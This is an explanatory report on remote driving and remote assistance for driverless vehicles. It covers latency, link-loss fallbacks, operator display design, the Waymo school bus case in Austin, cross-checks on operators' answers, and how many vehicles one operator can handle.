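While a picture is on its way to the operator, the machine keeps moving. The distance it covers in that time is:

distance travelled unseen = speed × delay

At 10 miles per hour, a car covers about 4.5 metres a second, so with a delay of 0.3 seconds it is 1.3 metres ahead of where the screen shows it.

| Speed | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
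| 2 mph | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 35 mph | 1.6 m | 4.7 m | 7.8 m |

A remote driver's command also takes time to reach the car. Suppose someone steps in front of a car travelling at 10 miles per hour. The picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the driver, the driver takes 1 second to react, and the brake command takes 0.08 seconds to reach the car. The car travels 6.2 metres before it starts to brake, compared with 4.5 metres with the driver aboard.

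The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven American developers for average and worst-case figures. It published these one-way delays, in milliseconds:

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | No figure |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 | No figure |
| Nuro | 200 | No figure |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | No figure |
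| Zoox | No figure | 333 |
| Aurora | No figure | No figure |
| Tesla | No figure | No figure |

Tesla's gap matters most because its operators may drive the car directly. The other figures are hard to compare because Markey's office does not specify whether they include delay from the camera, video compression and screen, which can exceed the network delay. In the driving simulator used in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), about 413 milliseconds passed between turning the wheel and seeing the result, even with no added network delay.

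### How much delay people can tolerate

Markey's office warns that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and cites a 2019 simulator experiment by Neumeier, Wintersberger and others. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' summary of that experiment, a delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly harm performance. At 300 milliseconds, performance clearly got worse in difficult tasks such as steering around pylons, but people often coped with simple or slow ones. Markey's office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, which is what most of the companies' operators provide.

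Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive a simulated car through situations its automation might not handle, including roadworks and a faulty railway crossing. Raising the added delay from 100 to 300 milliseconds made the drivers correct their steering more often. The crash rate was 2.3 times as high with the longer delay, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the longer delay caused more crashes.

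Published limits on delay vary widely. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) reports that some researchers expect performance to suffer above 170 milliseconds, while others accept 500 for simple tasks at low speed. There is more agreement that continuous driving becomes unmanageable above 700. Yet *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a test vehicle as safe below 20 kilometres per hour, although its steering could take up to 750 milliseconds to follow a command. At 20 kilometres per hour, the vehicle would travel 4.2 metres in that time. The safety judgement was based on about 250 seconds of steering data, too little to establish how the vehicle would perform in an emergency.

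A delay can affect people without their recognising it. Jernberg and Andersson ran three simulator experiments with 114 participants in total, most of whom did not know the delay would change between laps. Delays of up to 289 milliseconds commonly went unnoticed. Only three of the uninformed participants mentioned a delay, and two of them competed in online racing. Others thought the brakes had become stiff, the steering had become too sensitive, or they were getting tired. In a fourth experiment, 18 people remotely drove a real vehicle on a test track. Most noticed a change when the delay reached 495 milliseconds, but some blamed the wind at the track.

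Halving a vehicle's speed halves the distance it travels unseen during a delay. But Blissing and Bruzelius found in *Effects of visual latency on vehicle driving behavior* that drivers in a slalom experiment responded to a delayed picture by steering more and leaving wider margins, without slowing down. Having the vehicle limit its own speed as the delay grows would be more reliable than depending on the driver to slow down. With a half-second delay, for example, the vehicle would have to stay below 2 metres a second, or about 4.5 miles per hour, to travel less than 1 metre unseen.

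A changing delay is also harder to handle than a steady one, because a driver can learn to turn the wheel slightly early if the delay is always the same. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which people tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. Neumeier, Facchi and colleagues (2019) measured mobile networks over about 5,200 kilometres of driving and concluded that remote driving could be possible, but that the variation would make it difficult to use at all times. The missing worst-case figures are therefore a serious gap, because a low average doesn't rule out long delays. May Mobility has one of the lowest averages in the table but the highest worst case.

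The effect of a delay can also depend on where in the loop it occurs, which a single latency limit would not capture. *Latency impact on Quality of Experience in a virtual reality simulator* tested delays in a crane simulator. Adding up to 30 milliseconds to the display's updates had a strong effect, and some participants stopped because they felt ill. Delays in the hand controller had a significant negative effect only when the researchers added 800 milliseconds.

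### The Tesla crashes

Tesla's reports to the US road safety regulator describe several crashes while a remote operator was driving. The first was the July 2025 collision with a metal fence in Austin. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a second Austin crash, in January 2026, when the operator took control and hit a temporary construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Both cars had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers.

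A third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, the car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour while the operator was trying to recover it. This was the first crash report in which Tesla listed the driver type as remote. Electrek's count of such crashes later rose to five.

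These reports give who was driving, roughly how fast the car was going and what it hit. As Electrek and Engadget describe them, they do not give the delay, what the operator could see, whether any automatic braking was active, or why the monitors in Austin did not prevent the collisions. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car in each Austin crash would have travelled just over a metre before the operator saw it move, enough to matter near a kerb or barricade. In Houston it would have travelled less than 30 centimetres. A driver in the car might also have hit a hidden stump, but could have got out to look.

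The crash reports don't show how often remote driving goes wrong. Electrek emphasises that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, but this is true of any list of crashes. All three speeds were within Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, which probably reduced the damage but, as in Las Vegas, did not stop people from making mistakes.

### When the link fails

A remotely driven vehicle also needs a plan for losing contact with its driver altogether. It can detect a broken link only by noticing that messages have stopped arriving. In a typical design, the control station sends a message at regular intervals even if the operator does nothing, and each arrival restarts a timer on the vehicle. If the timer reaches its limit, the vehicle treats the link as lost and begins a fallback manoeuvre. The vehicle should also check the age of each message, because a command that arrives two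 seconds late can be worse than no command.

Designers must set the timer's limit long enough that the vehicle doesn't stop for brief interruptions that would pass by themselves, but short enough that it doesn't keep moving for too long without a driver. At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle with a half-second limit travels 7 metres before the brakes come on. Braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, a firm but not extreme rate, then takes another 28 metres and about four seconds.

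The link can also fail in only one direction. An operator may still see live video while none of their commands reach the vehicle, so the screen should show when the vehicle last confirmed a command.

What the vehicle does next depends on its automation. Several robotaxi companies told Markey that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach an operator in time. A remotely driven car without such automation may only be able to brake in its lane, where another vehicle can hit it from behind.

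*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a stop, starting from about 186,000 scenes in drone recordings of a straight city street. Each scene had a car or van following another vehicle. In the simulation, the vehicle in front lost its link and braked to a standstill, and the driver behind braked firmly after a set reaction time. The table gives the percentage of scenes that ended in a collision, using the simpler of two models of the driver behind.

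| Reaction time of the driver behind | Vehicle in front brakes firmly | Vehicle in front brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 seconds | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27% | 6% |
| 2.0 seconds | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65% | 37% |

If both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop. But the one behind doesn't start braking until its driver reacts. At 50 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it travels 21 metres before braking, so any smaller gap ends in a collision. Drivers often follow more closely because they expect to see why the car ahead might brake, but they cannot see that it has lost its data link.

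These percentages are not crash probabilities, because many scenes come from successive moments in the same two vehicles' journey, and the simulation leaves out swerving, automatic emergency braking in the vehicle behind, and how often links fail. Still, the results show that designers cannot assume a sudden stop is safe. Braking more gently reduces the danger from behind, but the vehicle then travels further without anyone steering it.

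One proposed remedy, from researchers at the Technical University of Munich, is to show the remote driver the path the vehicle would follow if it lost its connection and had to brake. The driver must keep this "free corridor" clear at all times. This lets the driver see a safeguard that would otherwise be invisible, but someone can still step into the corridor after the link fails. A short corridor also requires hard braking, which again risks a collision from behind.

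Operators now choose where to drive remotely mainly by network performance. The 2026 proposal by Brettin and colleagues would also require a fallback that works without the link. In one of the paper's examples, the automation can drive on a motorway in dry weather, and a separate fallback system can also bring the vehicle to safety in rain. A remote operator may therefore take over when it rains. If neither system can handle snow, nobody may operate the vehicle remotely in snow, even with a perfect connection and a skilled driver.

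This rule would remove much of the commercial appeal of remote driving, which companies often present as a way to handle whatever the automation cannot. The fallback system would itself be a form of high automation, as Brettin and colleagues acknowledge, so a company could not use remote drivers to avoid developing it. But braking in a straight line is a weak alternative, and British guidance they cite calls it "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

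An onboard fallback can also fail, as the drone's stored route did at Nogales after the engine stopped. Before the connection is lost, an operator needs to know what the fallback depends on, because they can't correct anything afterwards.

### What the screen should show

The losses described above suggest what a remote operator's display should contain. The table gives examples for a driverless car.

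| Information | Example | What the operator might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| Mode and authority | The car is waiting for a command, and emergency braking can override the operator | A stopped car will stay stopped |
| Age of the data | The picture is 0.3 seconds old, and an outline marks where the car is now | The car is where the picture shows it |
| Health of each safeguard | Collision avoidance has lost its left-hand sensor | The car will stop for anything in its way |
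| Intention | The path and speed that the car will use once it has permission | The car will pass on the side that the operator has in mind |
| Uncertainty | Objects that the car cannot classify and areas that it cannot sense | An empty part of the drawing is clear road |

A mode display helps prevent mode confusion, but it should also show who else can change the mode, such as a safety monitor in the car.

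The interface can show the age of a picture only if the camera attaches a time to each frame and the control station compares that time with its own clock when the frame appears on the screen. Measuring only the network delay would miss the time spent on compression and display. If the interface shows the age in milliseconds, the operator must still work out what it means for the car. Drawing an outline ahead of the car's apparent position, for example 1.3 metres ahead at 10 miles per hour, removes the need for that calculation.

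Drawings can also replace missing physical cues. Vay's display draws the car's expected path, with an extra metre on each side to help drivers keep clear of parked cars whose doors might open. One experienced driver told Hans and Adamy about lining up a box on the screen with the stop line and combining this with a feel for braking.

The display should show more than whether each safeguard is working or has failed. If a command has suspended collision avoidance for part of the road, as in the cardboard-box example, the display should show where and for how long.

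Alarms should reflect what will happen if nobody acts and how soon. The identical tones and unranked warnings at Nogales reflected neither. Ranking alarms by component would not have been much better, because how much a fault matters depends on what the machine is doing. A frozen side camera matters little on a parked car but is urgent when the operator is about to let the car turn across a cycle lane. An alarm that nobody in the control room can act on should go to someone who can, such as a maintenance crew.

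In their ship analysis, Hasbullah and Theotokatos traced some unsafe commands to confusing interfaces and recommended asking operators to confirm critical commands. Whether this is a good idea depends on the machine. If confirming takes one second, a ship at 12 knots travels about 6 metres in that time, which rarely matters in open water. A car at 10 miles per hour travels 4.5 metres, which could be enough to hit a pedestrian. Designers might therefore require confirmation before a car starts to move, but never before it stops.

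### Displays that changed what people did

Experiments give some support to these principles, but people do not always respond to a display as its designers expect. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) tested an interface for people monitoring automated vehicles. It showed the probability that each vehicle would need help, started a timer when a vehicle stopped, and displayed a visual alert after ten seconds. The researchers sometimes removed the alert, expecting participants to miss more vehicles that needed help, but participants were more likely to intervene without it.

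*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* explains this as pressure to act. When a car stands still for no obvious reason, doing something feels safer than waiting, and clear feedback about the car's state reassures the operator that waiting is acceptable. Participants may instead have learned to wait for the alert, and acted sooner when they could not rely on it. Designers would need to know which explanation is right, because operators who wait for an alert could be slow to help a vehicle that needs attention before the ten seconds are up. Either way, the result matters because unnecessary interventions carry risks. For example, a remote driver could steer a car over a kerb when it would have resolved its problem in another few seconds.

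A better picture does not always improve performance. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues compared video at 500 and 2,000 kilobits a second and found no reliable difference in crashes, although crashes were too rare to rule one out. With the longer delay, drivers using the better video kept almost the same average speed as under the best conditions, but the researchers could not establish this for the poorer video. They also describe a 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and others in which heavy compression lengthened reaction times. With milder compression, participants felt they had performed worse, but their measured performance did not drop significantly. Using more of the connection's capacity for sharper video may therefore help only up to a point, and it could leave less for side cameras or sound.

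Trautmannsheimer and colleagues suggest that an interface could monitor the operator's heart rate and simplify the display before the operator becomes overloaded. Their evidence for this is weak. They report that delay raised heart rate and shortened the interval between beats, but their results table contradicts this by showing a longer interval. They also did not test such a display.

In Jernberg and Andersson's third experiment, 26 participants knew exactly how much delay they had on each lap and another 26 did not. The informed drivers said they adapted by driving more defensively, but the two groups performed similarly, and neither had more major accidents. Jernberg and Andersson still recommend giving operators clear information about delay, because people in the test-track experiment who noticed an unexplained change became frustrated and sometimes almost hostile. With a delay figure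 on the screen, an operator can see why the car feels wrong, but the car should still reduce its own speed when the delay grows.

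## When the machine asks the operator a question

A remote driver has to work out from the screen what needs doing, while a remote assistant usually gets a specific question selected by the car's software and can often answer it with one click. That click may let a car move again when it had stopped for a good reason. The operator therefore needs to know what the car will do with each possible answer, and which wrong answers it can detect.

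### The steps of an exchange

| Step | What can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The automation detects doubt | It is confident but wrong, and sends no request | Testing before release |
| The car stops, slows or holds its position | It moves before anyone answers, or stops in a bad place | A suitable fallback state |
| The software composes a prompt | The prompt leaves out what matters, or asks about two things at once | Camera pictures that the operator can check against the prompt |
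| A person answers | The person misreads the picture or the question | Training, and a supervisor to consult |
| The automation uses the answer | It accepts a wrong answer, or a right one that is out of date | Rejection of unsafe advice, and a time limit on answers |
| The car moves | Nobody who knows about the answer watches the result | Monitoring until the movement is complete |

A car may detect a problem and act without waiting for an operator's reply. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a collision in San Francisco that left a pedestrian trapped under a Cruise robotaxi. The car alerted its operations centre but started to pull over before anyone replied, dragging the pedestrian. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a similar rule, under which a car that detects a collision pulls over with or without an operator's confirmation. This rule is safe only if the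 car can detect whether anyone is underneath it.

The prompt depends on how the software has identified the problem. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed an interface in which the operator picks from commands that suit the situation, such as "bypass from left" for a fallen branch. They assumed that a car that cannot resolve a problem can usually still identify it. If the car misidentifies the problem, the right command may be missing from the menu. The display also includes road signs that the car has already passed, to give operators some of the context they missed before connecting.

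Waymo sends each request to an operator certified for that type of question, and measures operators on correctness and handling time. Motional also tracks how long its operators take to connect and resolve a request. Quick answers matter because a waiting car may be blocking traffic, but a time target could discourage an operator from double-checking. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and its vehicles can adjust, delay or reject an operator's suggestion.

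Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an exchange in which the operator stays involved after answering the car. The operator places waypoints, confirms the path, watches the car follow it and can intervene if something goes wrong. Waymo's exchanges typically last only seconds, and the operator then returns to a pool to wait for another vehicle's request. It is unclear from Waymo's letter whether the operator sees the car complete the movement before returning to the pool.

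### The Austin school bus

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody aboard drove past a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the sequence of events based on video and other evidence.

The bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way and a speed limit of 35 miles per hour. It had stopped in the right-hand lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

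The Waymo car was coming the other way, in the left eastbound through-lane, and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane before an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

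The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary report does not specify what the operator's screen showed, how long the operator took to answer, whether the car's software had detected the stop arms, or how the software combined the answer with its own readings. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says the car relied on the operator's incorrect information, and Koopman writes in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that the operator contributed to the incident. Both go further than the NTSB, which lists the operator's answer and then the car's movement without stating that one caused the other. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the investigation will likely take 12 to 14 months, so a final report is unlikely before 2027.

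Waymo's cars had passed school buses in Austin before. Waymo explained one reason in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Software released in August 2025 sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the bus's way, so the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the January event. The defect does not involve a remote operator, and the NTSB has not linked it to the January event.

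The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's recall had worked, because most of the known violations came after it. Waymo said it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

### What a yes-or-no answer can release

The question in Austin was about the bus, but the answer to such a question can also determine whether the car keeps waiting. An operator who does not know this may treat the task as labelling a picture and give their best guess, even though they would want to be much surer before telling a driver to pass a bus full of children.

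"No" could also mean several things. The vehicle might not be a school bus, it might be a school bus with its signals off, or the operator might be unable to see any signals in the picture. The last case gives the car no reason to move, but if the operator can only answer "Yes" or "No", the software cannot distinguish it from the other two.

The operator and the software can also each rely on the other to catch mistakes. An operator may answer quickly because the company has explained that the car rejects dangerous advice, while the software may treat that answer as resolving the uncertainty that triggered the question. An engineer reviewing this design could count two safeguards, although neither would catch the other's mistake. The NTSB has not published anything that shows whether the operator in Austin reasoned this way or what answers the screen offered.

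### When the automation can reject advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their automation would not follow dangerous advice. How much protection this gives depends on what the car can check the advice against.

| The operator's answer | What the car can compare it with |
|---|---|
| A path around an obstacle | Its own detection of people and objects along the path |
| The state of a traffic light or a bus's signals | Often only the uncertain reading that prompted the question |
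| Permission to break a traffic rule | The risk of hitting something, but not necessarily whether the exception is justified |
| Confirmation that nobody is under the car | Very little, if its sensors cannot see there |

In Waymo's own example, an operator suggested a path, the car detected a cyclist about to enter it, and the car waited until the cyclist had gone. Waymo writes that it designed its automation to refuse unsafe paths and checks this in every software release. Even if that is true, it might give no protection against a wrong answer about a bus's signals. Zoox's broader assurance about guidance that conflicts with reality helps only if the vehicle has reliable evidence of its own.

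An earlier case gives clearer evidence than Austin that a car can act on an operator's wrong answer. In January 2024 a Waymo car drove through a red light after an operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car, but there were no reports of injuries. Koopman quotes an account in which Waymo itself attributed the error to the command, while the cause in Austin has not been established.

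A car that wrongly passes a school bus still has collision avoidance, but that does not make stopping unnecessary. Waymo noted in the recall report that the sensors for detecting pedestrians remained fully functional and that no collisions had occurred. But drivers must stop for school buses partly because a child can run out from somewhere hidden, leaving little time to brake. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a collision near a school in Santa Monica, California, where a student crossed between two vehicles in a queue. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked, which may well have reduced the harm, but it still hit her and caused minor injuries.

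### What a real cross-check needs

To check an operator's answer, the automation needs independent evidence, a rule for what to do if the evidence and the answer disagree, and a safe default while the disagreement lasts.

One answer may not be enough, even from an operator who is nearly always right. Suppose a car's software estimates a 90% chance that a bus's signals are active, and operators are right 98% of the time whether the signals are on or off. Out of 1,000 such requests, the signals are on in 900, and operators wrongly answer "No" in 18 of those. The signals are off in the other 100, and operators correctly answer "No" in 98. Of the 116 "No" answers, 18, or about 16%, are therefore wrong, and each of those would send the car past an active bus.

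The worse a mistake would be, the less risk the car should accept. If the designers consider passing a bus with active signals 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when the chance that the signals are active is below about 1 in 1,000. If a second operator, whose errors are independent of the first's, also answers "No", that chance falls to about 1 in 270, which is still too high. It would be higher if both operators were looking at the same poor picture.

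Better evidence would come from a source that does not share the first one's weaknesses, such as a camera with a different view of the stop arm. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests that Waymo could have avoided school buses by using online apps that track them. A car could also use such data to check whether the yellow vehicle ahead is a school bus on its route, but not whether its lights are flashing. The behaviour of other drivers is weak evidence. In Austin, four vehicles had passed the bus by the time the operator answered.

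The rule for disagreement should treat "Yes" and "No" differently. A single "Yes" could be enough to keep the car waiting, while a "No" would release it only if another source agreed. If the software still detected a flashing red light after a "No", the car would stay where it was and send a different view to a second operator, without revealing the first answer. Sometimes a correct "No" would not release the car right away, and designers have to accept that delay. A car that accepted every "No" would have no cross-check, though there would be no point in asking if it never accepted one.

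Waiting is a good default when the question concerns a school bus, because the bus's signals turn off once the children are aboard and the car can then reassess. It is less suitable when a traffic light has failed and may stay dark for hours, or when an ambulance is stuck behind the car. The default therefore has to depend on the type of question, and the operator needs to know which default applies. Otherwise, they may feel pressed to guess when waiting would do no harm.

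### Wording the prompt

The table applies four ways of designing a prompt to a stopped school bus.

| Design | Example | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What should the car do?" | The operator can mention something the software missed | The answer is slow to give and may be hard for software to use |
| Confirmation | "The car plans to pass the bus. Approve?" | The operator can see what approval will do | The operator may approve without looking for a reason to refuse |
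| Choice of paths | "Pass on the left, pass on the right, or wait?" | The operator can compare movements quickly | The best option may not be on the list |
| Request to describe | "Are the bus's red lights flashing, off, or not visible?" | The operator can report that the picture is inadequate | The operator may not know what the car will do with the description |

The Austin prompt asked the operator to describe the scene through a single yes-or-no question. Designers could instead ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus and what its lights are doing, and add a line such as "If you answer 'off', the car will pass the bus." If the operator answered "not visible", the car would stay stopped. These changes would address the ambiguities described above but would not help an operator who looked at the wrong vehicle.

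*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving a car a path: choosing one of several that the system offered, placing waypoints, and drawing a path with the mouse. In the experiment, 23 people used each method to guide simulated cars through roadworks, with between one and four cars requesting help at once. They clearly preferred choosing a path and rated it highest for usability, although it also led to lower satisfaction. They resolved the fewest requests when drawing.

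Part of this result may reflect how much work each method took. At the display's normal zoom, guiding a car through the roadworks took at least three inputs when choosing paths, seven with waypoints and ten when drawing. The simulation also had no delay, and the participants were not professional operators. A preference for choosing among paths does not show that people would notice if every path on offer were dangerous. The simulated cars avoided collisions themselves but did not check whether a path led out of the roadworks, so the participants alone had to judge that.

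Tener and Lanir tested their command menu with 14 expert remote operators, using a prototype with 175 screens. In one of the three scenarios, police blocked the road. The design addresses part of the problem in Austin, because commands such as "wait" and "bypass from left" name the car's next action. It also always shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control. But the test was a usability study, which is better at finding confusing screens than at measuring rare and dangerous mistakes.

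A test of wording would need many more answers. If operators wrongly released the car 2% of the time with one wording and 1% with another, researchers would need about 2,300 answers for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies could collect these answers without risk on the road. Waymo already trains operators on recordings of real events, and could show some operators the same bus encounters with different prompts.

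### Whether remote assistants have a safety role

The companies and their critics disagree about whether answering such questions is safety work. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), an industry group, describes automation that puts the vehicle into a fallback state when a situation exceeds its abilities, after which the vehicle can request help.

In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Darcyne Foldenauer, the consortium's director, gives the example of roadworks whose temporary lane lines lead onto the hard shoulder, where the car may not normally drive. The car asks the operator for confirmation, the operator gives it, and the car steers itself along the lines. The article classes this work as not safety-critical because nobody expects the operator to notice a danger and step in.

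There is a good engineering argument for requiring the vehicle to stay safe whatever the operator answers. An operator who connected a few seconds ago and is watching a delayed picture is badly placed to prevent a collision, and a company that relied on them to do so might put less capable automation on the road. The requirement also gives developers a clear standard to test against. European Union rules divide the work similarly. According to DGITM (2024), a French government transport directorate, the remote operator must not drive and the automation must keep performing the driving task. *Changing Lanes*, a transport newsletter, argues that Waymo's use of remote assistance is no scandal, but criticises the industry for preferring not to draw attention to it.

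Koopman argues that remote operators make life-and-death driving decisions, whether or not they have a steering wheel. They may have to interpret a police officer's gestures, judge whether a shape in the road is a person, or determine whether a car can move after a collision.

Koopman's main argument is a thought experiment about a tram-like vehicle that steers itself. At first, a driver on board works the accelerator and brake. The company moves the driver to a remote centre, replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons, and then automates most of the stopping and starting. Eventually the person connects only when the vehicle can't reliably identify the colour of a traffic light and displays the question "Is this light green or red?" Pressing "go" still makes the vehicle move. Finally, the company renames the driver a "remote assistant" and changes nothing else. Koopman finds no step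 at which the person stopped being responsible for running a red light.

This matters to anyone the vehicle injures. In the United States, a victim can sue a careless driver, and often the driver's employer, for negligence. Suing a manufacturer over a defective product is slower, more expensive and harder to win. Yoshida, in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, describes Koopman's concern that a victim could win neither kind of case. The company could argue that the operator had no safety role, and the victim's lawyers might be unable to prove a defect in the software.

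Koopman would make the manufacturer responsible for any negligent driving while the automation is engaged, including when it acts on bad advice from an operator. He warns that holding operators personally responsible would let companies shift blame onto them for faults in the automation. If the automation cannot handle a situation, he would have a qualified human driver take over completely.

This remedy is closer to the industry's position than the dispute suggests. In the AutoVision News article, Koopman welcomed the AVSC document because it left the vehicle fully responsible for safety. If companies accept that responsibility, it is reasonable to hold them to it when the vehicle follows an operator's wrong answer. They would then have a strong incentive to build cross-checks that catch such errors.

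One weakness of the thought experiment is that it assumes pressing "go" almost guarantees movement. If the car independently confirmed that the light was green before moving, the operator would have much less influence. The companies say their cars do check advice, but at least one harmful command got through, in the 2024 red-light incident.

The two sides also use "safety role" in different senses. An operator may have no duty to watch for danger and still be able to cause it with a wrong answer. The British standards body's definition in BSI (2023) allows for both. It excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance but lists safety among what remote assistance supports. AVSC (2026), which the industry consortium published in August, gives guidance on assistants' training and the human factors that affect their performance. This is not an admission that Koopman is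 right, because companies may want competent operators simply to keep their service running. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a wrong answer does not matter.

A company could settle part of the dispute by giving its automation deliberately wrong answers in simulation and publishing the share it rejects, separately for paths, signals and exceptions to traffic rules. Waymo must already have some of these results for paths, since it tests whether each release refuses bad ones. If the automation rejected nearly all wrong answers of every type, the industry's description would be largely right. If it rejected bad paths but accepted wrong answers about signals, operators would need to know that the car was relying on them to be right about signals.

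## One team of operators for many machines

Even a correct answer does little good if the car has blocked a junction for twenty minutes waiting for it. The wait depends on how many cars need help and how many operators are on duty, and every operator adds to the company's wage bill. A company that employed one operator per car would save little compared with employing drivers. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that no jurisdiction required that ratio, and that a small team looking after a large fleet could cut costs substantially.

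Waymo disclosed in February 2026 that it had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one operator for about 43 vehicles, though some of the fleet will be parked or charging. Waymo was also providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so remote assistance can average at most about 106 seconds of operator time per ride. The real figure is probably much lower, since operators who were always busy could not answer promptly. Nobody outside the company can calculate it without knowing how often the cars send requests for help.

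Regulators can also set the ratio. According to a post on Human Progress, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule.

### How many machines one person can handle

Roboticists use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a common version of the formula:

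fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long an operator then needs to deal with the machine. Suppose a driverless car runs for 59.5 minutes without help and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's time. The full cycle takes 60 minutes, so the fan-out, the number of such cars one operator could in theory look after, is 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120.

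In practice the number would be lower. An operator who switches to a new car must first find out where it is and what has happened around it. If rebuilding this situation awareness takes 15 seconds each time, the fan-out drops to about 80. The formula also leaves out waiting. An operator with 120 of these cars would be busy every second of the hour, which works only if the cars need help one after another. If two need help at once, one has to wait. Finally, the formula treats the cars as independent, so it does not cover cars that block each other.

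Most experiments have found much smaller numbers, because they used machines that need frequent attention. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot on a search-and-rescue task. The fan-out was 1.66 if the robot could not plan for itself and 2.30 if it could, so the robot took up about 60% of the person's time without planning and 43% with it. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an experiment by Olsen and Wood, who had people assign search goals to simulated robots. Adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, though Olsen and Wood suspected this limit depended heavily on the task. Other work cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* put the number at 8 to 12.

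Larger fleets also make it harder to keep track of the whole operation. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a tabletop display for supervising drones, explains that operators must keep switching their attention between individual drones and the overall mission. This can raise their workload and weaken their situation awareness, especially when information is spread across separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps.

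Watching machines takes far more attention than answering their requests. In NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers*, the psychologist Jing Feng says that remote operators monitor two vehicles very well but perform significantly worse with four. Waymo's operators can each handle more cars because they do not watch them continuously. But 70 people could not watch every car if a software fault made that necessary.

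### The control room as a queue

For a team that shares its requests, the useful measure is the offered load, which is the average number of operators that the requests would keep busy:

offered load = requests per hour × handling time in hours

All figures in this example except the team and fleet sizes are invented. Suppose 70 operators serve 3,000 cars, and each request takes 30 seconds. One operator can handle 120 requests an hour, so the team can handle 8,400. If each car sends one request an hour, the requests will keep 3,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 25 operators busy.

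Sharing requests among all 70 operators keeps waits short. If each operator served a fixed group of 43 cars, the operator would be busy 36% of the time, so about 36% of requests would have to wait. In a shared pool, a request waits only if all 70 operators are busy, which would practically never happen if requests arrived at random and independently.

Suppose a power cut raises demand to 12,000 requests an hour. Handling them all would take 100 operators. The team can clear only 8,400 an hour, so the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour, or one car every second. The growth would eventually slow, because a waiting car sends no further requests. If each of the 3,000 cars sends one request for every 15 minutes of driving, the backlog levels off at about 830 cars and each request waits about six minutes. Delays could be worse in practice, since stopped cars block other cars and operators need longer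 to understand a jammed junction. If handling time doubled to a minute, the team could clear only 4,200 requests an hour.

The power cut is a common cause of requests from many machines, so those requests are no longer independent and sharing a team becomes less efficient. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw (2019) therefore models a support centre whose requests arrive in large batches, and calculates the chance that they exceed the team's capacity.

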